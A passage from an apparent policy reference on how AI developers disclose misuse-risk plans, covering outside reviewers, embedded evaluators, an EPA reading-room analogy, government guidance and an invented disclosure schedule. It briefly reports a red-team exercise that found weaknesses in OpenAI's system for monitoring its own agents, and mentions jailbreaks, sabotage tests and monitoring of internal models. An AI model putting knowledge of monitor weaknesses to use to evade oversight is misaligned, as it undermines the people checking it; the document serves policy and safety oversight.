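A second review, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026), describes the contract terms more clearly. The two organisations had a non-disclosure agreement, and Anthropic could redact sensitive information or veto the whole review. Anthropic used neither power, even though METR wrote that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to support its conclusion. METR still accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests.

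The main evidence was a survey of 16 Anthropic employees about whether the model could soon replace a junior researcher. The lowest probability they could choose was "less than 50%", which is far from "very low". Anthropic had reported that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold. METR learned that one employee had never directly answered the question, and it expected Anthropic to correct the statement. A reader of the public report could have criticised the survey's size, but only someone with access to the private material could have found that error.

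METR did not review the report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons, saying it lacked expertise in those fields. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, later published a pilot review of the February report and then began work on the chemical and biological chapter of the August one.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. An embedded evaluator can talk to staff and look at internal records over months, so it is more likely than a reviewer to notice what a report leaves out.

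Anthropic's arrangement with METR, an outside evaluator, began in October. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Anthropic has given up its veto over METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted text.

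Reuters had reported days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. METR had proposed that evaluators be able to interview staff privately, publish on time and say what they could not see. Anthropic's final terms with METR were much more open than its veto of a few months before.

SecureBio, the evaluator that studies misuse most directly, has less freedom than METR. Anthropic is setting up three levels of access. METR is alone at the top level and can publish a critical report without Anthropic's permission. Evaluators at the middle level receive more information than those at the lowest and can also publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge. SecureBio is at the lowest level, where evaluators do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish, so it would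 need permission to release a critical report on biological misuse. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after its current review.

The ban on customer data also matters more for misuse than for most other risks, because the best evidence of how much misuse gets past a company's monitoring is in its customers' conversations. Evaluators who can't read them have to rely on Anthropic's statistics or on simulated attacks. Privacy is a good reason for the ban, but Anthropic could reduce the problem by letting evaluators choose which statistics it calculates.

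OpenAI was further behind. In October it said it was still finalising contracts with outside assessors, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). The same month, METR published the results of an exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. They found several new weaknesses. The exercise gave outsiders useful access to operating detail, but it was temporary and concerned the company's agents rather than misuse by customers.

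### Sharing among developers

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern.

This channel is useful for jailbreaks that work on several companies' models. If Alder discovers one, it can send the technique to its competitors the same day so they can test their own safeguards. Alder doesn't have to reveal how its classifier works, so it loses little commercially.

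But competitors are poor judges of each other's plans. They have no duty to tell the public if Alder's safeguards are inadequate, and they might face the same criticism themselves. They must also be careful about competition law, since a discussion of safety could drift into release dates or prices. A developer outside the Forum may never hear about the jailbreak. Sharing a banned user's identity would stop him from simply moving to another company, but it would also raise privacy problems, especially if Alder had banned him by mistake.

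The public learns almost nothing from this channel except that it exists. It can reduce misuse, but people outside the industry can't use it to judge whether a particular plan is sound.

### Reading rooms for chemical accidents

Since 1999, American chemical plants with large amounts of certain dangerous substances, such as chlorine, have had to file risk management plans with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Only part of each plan is published. The plan describes the plant's recent accidents, how it prevents new ones and how it would respond to an emergency. It also estimates how far a toxic cloud or explosion could reach in the worst case, and how many people live within that distance.

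The EPA originally intended to put the plans on the internet. The FBI and the chemical industry objected that a searchable national collection of worst-case scenarios would help terrorists choose targets. In August 1999 Congress passed a law that temporarily exempted the scenarios from freedom-of-information requests while the government studied the question. The Justice Department concluded that posting them online would increase the risk of an attack, and the EPA found that public access would encourage plants to become safer.

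In August 2000, the government compromised by placing paper copies of the scenarios in at least 50 supervised reading rooms. Visitors must show identification, and they can take notes but not make photocopies. Each month they can read the scenarios for up to ten plants anywhere in the country, plus any near their home or workplace. The government also restricted how officials could use the scenarios, but let them have copies for their work. Most of the rest of each plan stayed public.

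The programme covers about 12,000 plants, so a person limited to reading about ten a month would need 100 years to read about them all. The limit makes it hard to rank targets across the country, but a resident can still easily check a nearby plant. The EPA also let people ask whether a particular address was within a plant's danger zone, which answered many residents' main question without giving them the scenario.

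Evidence on the results is weak. In 2006 the Center for American Progress, a think tank, identified 284 facilities that had switched to safer chemicals or processes. Fear of terrorism after September 2001 gave plants another reason to switch, so it is unclear how many did so because of disclosure. The absence of a major attack doesn't show that the reading rooms prevented one, either. The rooms are clearly harder to use for residents who live far from one or can't visit during working hours.

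Even the public part of the plans has at times become harder to get. The EPA removed plans from its website after the 2001 attacks, though people could still request them. In 2024 it launched an online tool to search the less sensitive parts and issued a rule requiring plants to answer requests for information from people within six miles. It took the tool down in April 2025 and began to reconsider the rule that year. In early 2026 it appears to have proposed cutting back much of the rule. The 1999 law remained in place.

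An AI reading room would work well for some parts of a misuse-risk plan and badly for others. A worst-case chemical scenario is most dangerous as part of a searchable list, so rationing access removes much of the danger. Rationing would not protect the number of suspicious requests that triggers a ban, because a visitor could memorise it in one visit. A fuller threat profile or an account of how testers attacked the safeguards might be more suitable, if the exact laboratory steps and working jailbreaks were left out. The EPA also had every plan before it decided what to show to whom, whereas no American agency routinely receives AI developers' full plans. The room would be empty until a law or an agreement changed that.

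### Dependence, workload and second-hand trust

Reviewers may be reluctant to criticise a company that pays them or controls their access. Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Anthropic will pay Accenture, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

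Financial auditing shows why reviewers' financial independence matters. Arthur Andersen earned more from consulting for Enron in 2000 than from auditing its accounts, and Enron collapsed the next year after an accounting fraud. US law now bars auditors of public companies from selling those companies many other services. Illinois has a similar rule against financial interests beyond the fee. Anthropic's policy rules out reviewers with a financial interest in the company, but it covers reviews of the company's Risk Reports and may not extend to embedded evaluators.

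Some non-profits can fund their work without developers' money. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But they still need developers to give them access, and a company that disliked a review could choose someone else for the next one. Illinois also lets developers choose their auditors.

A company's influence affects how much readers should learn from a review. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plan has an even chance of being adequate. An independent reviewer approves 90% of adequate plans and 20% of inadequate ones, while a dependent reviewer approves 95% and 70%. The chance that an approved plan is adequate is

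*0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2) ≈ 82%* for the independent reviewer, and

*0.95 / (0.95 + 0.7) ≈ 58%* for the dependent one.

The dependent reviewer's approval is barely better than a coin toss as evidence that a plan is adequate, but its criticism is much more informative. The reviewer rejects 5% of adequate plans and 30% of inadequate ones, so a rejected plan has about an 86% chance of being inadequate, close to the 89% for the independent reviewer. METR's statement that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate therefore deserves considerable weight, particularly because Anthropic could have vetoed it.

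A veto can also prevent criticism from being published at all. Anthropic partly addressed this by letting METR say throughout the process that it was reviewing the report, so people would have noticed if no review had followed. Any reviewer that needs permission to publish should have the same right to announce that it has started.

The shortage of reviewers is harder to solve. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", security consultant Jacob Krell said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He argued that METR's team would spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents and that some things would go unread. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic had compared the arrangement to the resident examiners that regulators place in large banks. But Krell pointed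 out that banks get larger teams and have decades of established procedure.

A small team can still choose documents at random, as an official could with redactions, so the company won't know in advance which ones the team will read. But the team still needs expertise, and few people understand both AI models and the practical difficulties of making a pathogen. Many of those people already work for AI companies or governments. If Illinois requires audits before enough specialists are available, auditors may check developers' paperwork competently but their biological safeguards poorly.

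More reviewers also mean more places from which information can leak. METR (2026) sorts what it receives into six levels of confidentiality, from public to information that only a few of its staff can see. It still had two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later probed its systems for weaknesses, though METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. A reviewer that held a developer's working jailbreaks would be a more attractive target, so it may be safer for reviewers to read such details on the developer's computers, as METR's embedded staff can.

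Even with a good review, the public has to trust an outside reviewer's judgment in place of the company's. People already trust bank examiners and food inspectors this way, but those officials answer to a government, and their methods are better established. AI reviewers can earn some of the same trust by publishing their contracts, the limits on their access and their disagreements with the company. Reviews by groups with different backers would also help, because a single reviewer's blind spots would matter less.

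METR has acknowledged that its current methods would not withstand a developer that tried to game a review. In that case, employees are the best protection, because they know what the reviewer didn't see. Anthropic shares its full Risk Reports with at least 200 of its employees, and any of them could object if the public version were misleading. But they have to feel safe doing so. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said publicly that they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, CNBC reported. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, said that his former colleagues were afraid to speak.

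## What context-specific guidance would have to specify

An outside reviewer can read a passage that a company has withheld, but needs a standard for judging whether withholding it was right. NIST's draft guidance and the state laws let developers set most of that standard, even though Singer, Bateman and colleagues expect early choices about the level of detail to shape California's oversight for years. Context-specific guidance would explain how a general practice, such as describing safeguards as fully as is safe, applies to a particular harm, model and reader.

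### Facts that should change the amount disclosed

The kind of harm determines how long a detail stays dangerous and whether outsiders can observe the harm directly. Disclosure should also depend on the model's capability. If a model can't do a dangerous task, its developer can publish nearly all the evidence, because little of it would help an attacker. The developer of a more capable model has more to withhold, but the public also has more reason to want an account of the safeguards. The public report should therefore get longer as capability rises, even if it covers a smaller share of the full plan.

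The form of release determines what outsiders can find out for themselves.

| Form of release | What outsiders can learn unaided | Effect on disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted | How the model responds, but not how the developer monitors accounts | Publish how well the monitoring works and keep its settings private |
| Vetted users only | Very little, unless they qualify | Publish who qualifies and roughly how many have access; give those users fuller test results |
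| Open weights | Almost anything about the model's behaviour, with no time limit | Publish most of the plan before release, because the developer can't recall the model |
| Internal only | Nothing, unless the company or an employee tells them | Inform a regulator or reviewer early and tell the public roughly what the model can do |

Internal use is easy to overlook. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic used an early version of Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, internally from 24 February 2026, six weeks before it announced the model on 7 April. California requires a transparency report only when a company deploys a model, so a developer could use a dangerous model internally for that long without publishing a report on it.

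The U.S. AI Safety Institute's only guidance on developer size is that companies may carry out its practices differently depending on their size and resources. Being small is a good reason for a company to have shorter forms and outside help, but not to stay silent about a dangerous model, since its model can do as much harm as a large company's.

The institute said more about audiences. It listed eight groups besides developers, from cloud companies to ordinary users, and matched several of them to its objectives. For example, it referred cloud companies to the advice on protecting model weights and said outside evaluators could review the records on threat profiles, tests, safeguards and monitoring. This is the closest the draft comes to showing who needs which record. But the institute wrote the list mainly to tell each group what to do, and it didn't say how much detail each should receive.

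### Chemical and biological misuse

The U.S. AI Safety Institute wrote one appendix on chemical and biological misuse and another on cyber misuse. The appendices differ most in what developers should disclose by default.

| | Chemical and biological appendix | Cyber appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Benchmarks, expert review and trials with human participants, often on harmless substitutes | Direct tests on real or realistic systems in isolation |
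| Safeguards | Stricter access for more dangerous abilities; cooperation with DNA suppliers | Account monitoring; early access for defenders; layered defences |
| Disclosure of risk assessments | Case by case, with examples of what to publish and what to restrict | In full where possible |
| Disclosure of test methods | Specific suggestions for each kind of test | General advice to document and standardise |
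| Disclosure about safeguards | No specific advice | Publish detection methods if they would still work afterwards |

The biological appendix contains the draft's only lists of what to publish and what to restrict. The institute suggested that developers could publish their general method for writing threat profiles, broad categories of attacker, the factors they use to rank scenarios, how they estimate risk, and how they chose their experts. It suggested more care with detailed scenarios, risk estimates for particular scenarios, newly discovered routes to harm, information about specific pathogens, and the steps needed to obtain a biological agent or carry out an attack.

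The public list consists almost entirely of methods, and the restricted list contains most of the findings. A developer that followed both lists closely would tell the public how it estimates risk but not what it found. That seems too cautious. An estimate for one named pathogen might point attackers towards it, but an estimate for all biological misuse of a model wouldn't. The institute's wording allows developers to publish the broader figure.

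Its advice on tests is more generous. For a trial that compares novices with and without a model's help, it suggested disclosing the sample size, the time allowed, how the developer chose participants and how it stopped the two groups from sharing information. Such details rarely help an attacker, and readers can't interpret the result without them. Suppose that 30% of novices with the model complete a laboratory task, compared with 20% of those without it. If each group has *n* people, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is roughly

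*0.10 ± 1.96 × √[(0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8) / n]*

With 50 people in each group, the interval runs from about −7 to 27 percentage points, so the model may not have helped. With 500 in each group, it runs from about 5 to 15 points, which is good evidence that the model helped. If a developer published only the 10-point difference, readers could not tell which of these it had found.

The institute also warned that harmless details can become dangerous in combination. A developer might name a class of virus in one chapter, list laboratory skills in another and break down test scores by skill in a third. A reader who put these together could work out where the model helps most. A paragraph-by-paragraph check would miss this, so somebody has to read the public version as a whole. Export controls and rules on pathogen research may also limit what a developer can publish or share.

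The institute matched safeguards to how much legitimate use each ability has. Summarising scientific papers has many legitimate uses, so basic identity checks and monitoring may be enough. Help with laboratory problems is more dangerous and may require proof that the user belongs to a recognised institution. Help with spreading an agent has almost no legitimate use and needs the tightest restrictions. But the institute didn't suggest what developers should publish about these safeguards. A developer could keep secret how many people have the highest access level, or how often its identity checks fail, and still follow the appendix.

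### Cyber misuse

In the cyber appendix, the U.S. AI Safety Institute suggested estimating how much a model would add to existing attacks. A model can save attackers time, raise their success rate or bring in people who previously lacked the skill. If it automates work that takes up 20% of an attacker's time, the attacker can carry out 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 times as many attacks. If such attacks cost victims $4 billion a year (an invented figure), the model could add $1 billion a year. The institute cautioned that the real effect could be smaller, because extra targets may be harder to break into, or larger, because attacks that take less work may attract more criminals.

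Outsiders can correct estimates like this one. Security companies know what attacks cost, and researchers can challenge the assumption about time saved. The institute therefore wanted developers to share their full analysis where possible, and to publish at least their methods, data sources and open questions if parts were too sensitive. A biological estimate would benefit from similar criticism, but fewer people are qualified to give it and the details are more dangerous.

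The institute also recommended that developers publish information about misuse they have found and share more sensitive detection methods with smaller, trusted groups. It did not explain how a developer should decide whether publishing a method would make it ineffective, or how long defenders should have a powerful model before anyone else. Early access lets defenders find and repair flaws first, but the institute acknowledged that repairs are often slow and that many old systems can no longer receive them. If developers had to wait until every system was safe, they could never release the model more widely, so guidance would need to set a date.

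### Sexual abuse imagery

The draft covers sexual images of children and sexual images of real people made without their consent. The institute described both as current harms but wrote no appendix on them. An appendix would have to rely on different evidence, because people already use image models to make these images and the developer of a hosted model can count the cases it detects.

A count would be much less useful for biological weapons than for abuse images, which are common enough for changes in the count to be informative. In the invented AI assistant example at the start of this reference, novices succeed on average 0.2 times a year with safeguards and 1.2 times a year without them. If successes occur independently, the chance of a year with none is about 82% with safeguards and 30% without. A developer with no safeguards could therefore truthfully report zero attacks in almost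 one year out of three.

Such counts need a denominator. Suppose a company detects 300 attempts among 10 million image requests in one year and 450 among 30 million the next. The number of detected attempts has risen by half, but the rate has fallen from 30 to 15 per million requests. The company should also disclose any change in its detection methods.

Publishing these figures teaches an offender almost nothing. Companies in the United States already have to report apparent child sexual abuse material to a national clearinghouse, so many have part of the data. Testing is harder because a developer can't lawfully generate images of abused children to find out whether its model will. The institute suggested testing whether a model can make explicit videos of adults, as partial evidence. Because these tests are weaker, the public report should give more space to incident counts and the time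 taken to act on victims' complaints. The developer should keep phrases that get past its filters private until it has blocked them.

### Disclosures about internal models

Two proposals from 2026 go into more detail than NIST, though both concern models that companies use internally. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Jacob Charnock and three co-authors list 15 questions for developers to answer about any model that does privileged work inside a company, such as writing training code or evaluating other models, even if customers can also use it. They weigh the benefits and risks of disclosing each of four categories of information and suggest ways to reduce the risks.

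| Category | Example of information | Benefit | Risk | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Whether an internal model belongs to the same family as a public one | A clue to what safety training it had | Reveals research strategy | Tell regulators first and the public after a short delay |
| Usage | How long models work without human direction | Shows how large an accident could become | Reveals working methods; attracts criticism | Publish a general description; share details with trusted outsiders |
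| Safety mitigations | How the company stress-tested its monitoring | Evidence that the monitoring works | Exposes weak points | Publish a redacted account; send the rest securely |
| Governance | Which uses the company forbids | Shows whether it has considered serious threats | May reveal poor internal processes | Publish a summary; let outsiders review the rest in confidence |

Charnock et al. would prioritise four questions because they expect the answers to be useful and easy to provide. The questions are which worrying behaviours the company monitors and how it would respond to them, how much internal models' abilities differ from those of public models, which safeguards are in place, and how many changes to the training process a human expert reviews.

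They also distinguish training that shapes a model's behaviour from safeguards that catch particular violations. A description of a monitoring system might reveal a specific weakness, but a general account of the training usually doesn't.

They nearly always recommend giving the public a summary and trusted outsiders the details. They leave the question of which items belong in which report to future research, and expect developers to decide in the meantime. They don't estimate how much staff time the reports would take, and they acknowledge that outsiders may be unable to verify the contents. Their claim that developers have only weak incentives to mislead is less convincing, because it depends mainly on the written record later exposing companies that do.

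### One report for three legal regimes

In a guide for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, Delaney and colleagues propose a single standard for reports on internal use under California's law, New York's law and the EU's code. The developer would present evidence on means, motive and opportunity, both for harm that a model causes on its own initiative and for harm by employees or contractors. An employee's means include what the company's best model can do, and their opportunity depends on access controls and monitoring.

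Under this proposal, developers would report to regulators as completely as reasonably possible and redact public summaries to protect intellectual property or public safety. Details about stopping malicious employees would go into a confidential annex, because an employee could use them to avoid detection. The annex would include the number of people who can use versions of a model that lack the usual safety filters.

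Several of their rules would make it harder to fill reports with empty reassurance. A developer must present the strongest arguments against its own conclusion and state its uncertainty. If it leaves out a type of evidence that the guide lists, it must explain why that evidence would be uninformative, since readers otherwise can't tell a deliberate omission from a gap in the assessment. In their example, METR explained in its report on GPT-5 that the model's limited abilities made some sabotage tests unnecessary.

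The length of a report depends on how much the risk has grown. If a new model or a serious incident undermines the previous argument for safety, the developer updates the report within 14 days. Otherwise, it files a quarterly report, which can mostly reaffirm the previous one and reuse recent tests that are still valid. Charnock et al. propose a similar schedule, with a report after any significant change or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. They also want companies to report new privileged uses that don't appear to raise the risk.

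### What carries over to misuse plans

The section on employees already covers one kind of misuse. The rules on omissions, counterarguments and updates also apply to misuse by customers, as does Delaney and colleagues' warning that an argument based on a model's lack of ability will weaken as models improve.

Evidence about users' motives in one setting is a poor guide to users' motives in another. A company can check the backgrounds of 50 employees with special access, but it knows very little about the intentions of millions of customers. For customers, it has to rely on what the model can do and how well the safeguards limit access.

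The monitoring question, which Charnock et al. put among their top four, also needs a narrower answer for misuse. A company can tell the public that it monitors for attempts to make weapons, but it shouldn't list the exact signs it looks for.

Delaney and colleagues judge an internal model by how much risk it adds beyond publicly available systems. If every developer justified its public models that way, each could cite the others' models, and the total risk could keep rising. A misuse plan should also compare a model's risk with the risk that existed before such models. OpenAI does this for biological misuse by measuring how much more a model helps than the tools available in 2021.

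### An invented disclosure schedule

Juniper, an imaginary developer, has two models almost ready. It will host the larger one on its own service. In tests, this model helped novices fix failed laboratory procedures and found 40 previously unknown flaws in widely used software. Juniper will publish the weights of the smaller one, which did worse on biological and cyber tests than open models that have been downloadable for a year. Juniper used the same examples to train both models to refuse harmful requests.

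| Plan item | Hosted model | Open model | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds and rule for stopping a release | Public | Public | Attackers gain little, and readers can notice a broken promise |
| General threat profiles | Public | Public | Readers can point out a missing attacker |
| Laboratory step at which the model helps most | Government and specialist reviewers | None found; the comparison with older models is public | The step could guide an attacker |
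| Test scores, sample sizes and methods | Public, except methods that would teach an attacker | Public, including scores after hostile retraining | Anyone can retrain the open model |
| Biological test questions and answers | Reviewers | Reviewers | The answers are dangerous whichever model took the test |
| Safeguard design | Outline public; full design to reviewers | Public, after a check for shared weaknesses | Businesses need to know what protection to add to the open model |
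| Red team's success rate | Public after repairs | Public before release | Juniper can't repair downloaded copies |
| Number of suspicious requests that triggers a ban | Internal files, which reviewers can inspect | Doesn't exist | Attackers could stay just below the number |
| Network that protects the weights | Internal files; government on request | Unnecessary after release | A thief could study the defences |
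| Residual risk and reasons for release | Range and main assumptions public; full calculation to reviewers and government | All public a month before release | Juniper can't reverse the open release |
| Misuse incidents | Counts public; serious cases to government | Counts of cases that others report; serious cases to government | Juniper can't see how people use downloaded copies |

Only three rows are the same for both models. Most of the others differ because Juniper can change the hosted model after release, or because the open model is less capable. If the two were equally capable, Juniper would have to withhold the dangerous laboratory step for both, and would have a strong reason not to publish the open model's weights.

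Because the open and hosted models share refusal training, a jailbreak that attackers find on the open model may also work on the hosted one. Juniper should therefore schedule disclosure for the two models together, so that it can try the open model's known weaknesses on the hosted model and repair any that work there before publishing them.

The 40 software flaws need their own timetable. Juniper can publish the number immediately, privately tell each software maker about its flaws, and publish the details after a repair or after 90 days, a common deadline in computer security. If a flaw affects hospital equipment that can't receive updates, Juniper could ask a government agency whether to extend the deadline.

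For residual risk, suppose Juniper estimates that the hosted model will add between 0.02 and 0.3 successful biological attacks a year. The range is wide mainly because Juniper doesn't know how many people will try. If it publishes the range and this explanation, readers can see how uncertain the estimate is and which assumption to question, while attackers learn nothing practical. The full calculation contains estimates for particular pathogens, so Juniper sends it only to reviewers and the government.

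### A minimum standard

Juniper's schedule suggests a minimum that would work for both kinds of release. Every developer would publish its capability thresholds, its rule for stopping a release, a general profile of the attackers it considered, and the kinds of safeguard it uses. It would also report the tests it ran, with sample sizes and overall scores, how often testers got past the safeguards, why it decided to release the model, and how much misuse it knows about. A developer that hasn't done one of these things would have to say so. Cedar has almost no safeguards, and this requirement would stop it from using general statements to conceal this.

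The developer would also list every subject on which it has withheld information, including information it left out without a visible redaction. For each subject, it would give its reason for withholding and say what kind of outsider has seen the full text. If naming a subject would itself be dangerous, the developer could describe it more broadly, provided a reviewer agrees.

Acceptable grounds for withholding information would be danger to the public, damage to a safeguard that still works, trade secrets, and legal duties such as privacy. Embarrassment would never be enough. A developer that cites danger to the public would state what it assumes about attackers and reviewers in the break-even test. A trade secret could justify withholding a classifier's training examples but not its failure rate. A developer that cites both danger and commercial value would have to explain each separately.

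How much checking a plan needs depends on the model's capability. If the model has crossed one of the developer's thresholds, a reviewer with expertise in that harm should read the full plan and publish an opinion on whether the withheld parts change the plan's conclusions. If the model's weights will be open, this review has to happen before release. An Illinois auditor or the EU's AI Office could do some of this work, and a contract would have to cover the rest. For a weaker model, occasional random checks should be enough.

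Every decision to withhold information would have an end date or a date for reconsideration. The developer would reconsider within 14 days if it repaired the flaw, changed the form of release or withdrew the model, or if someone else published the same information. Otherwise, it would reconsider once a year. It could keep withholding a biological test answer indefinitely, but the reviewer would have to agree to each renewal. If Juniper published the hosted model's weights, it would need to revise nearly every row of its schedule before the release.

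### Cost, obsolescence and box-ticking

Small developers could reasonably object to the cost. Charnock and co-authors expect the first report to account for most of the expense of their own proposal, but they give no figures, and misuse reports would require different work. The minimum would be fairly cheap for a model clearly weaker than older public ones, because its developer could compare benchmark scores without running a laboratory trial. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommended such comparisons for organisations with limited resources. A company that adapts another developer's model could also reuse the original report and test only what it changed.

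This saving disappears if a small company makes a dangerous model. A twenty-person company that retrains an open model on data about viruses may need specialist tests and a reviewer it can't afford. A public fund or a government institute could pay for the review. If nobody pays for it, the company should delay the release.

Guidance can also go out of date quickly. A rule that names a benchmark becomes useless once every new model gets nearly full marks, so the minimum should specify what a test has to establish, and a separate list that officials can update should name the acceptable tests. Safeguards change even faster than tests. Suppose a developer must update its report when the share of harmful requests that get through rises by one percentage point. Ten safeguard changes that each raise the share by 0.3 points would add three points without triggering an update. The quarterly report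 that Delaney and colleagues recommend would catch this cumulative increase.

Some evidence supports the worry about box-ticking. *RiskRAG* (2025) examined about 450,000 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. By July 2024, only 64,000 had a section on risks, and only 2,672 of those sections (about 4%) were unique. Many of the models were probably harmless, and copying may be reasonable when one model is a slightly altered version of another. But the figures suggest that a "risks" heading alone won't make developers think about risks.

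The minimum would be harder to satisfy with copied text because it would require results for a specific model, explanations of omissions and, for dangerous models, an outside opinion. A developer could still write a weak argument against its own conclusion, or choose attackers that its safeguards easily stop. Reviewers could look for passages that would fit any other company's model and ask the developer to replace them with evidence about its own model.

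Charnock et al. also acknowledge that developers may treat any published standard as the most they need to do. Alder, which already publishes 60 pages, could cut its report to the minimum and claim to have complied. Guidance could discourage this by requiring companies to explain why they have stopped publishing something, as California does for material changes to a safety framework.
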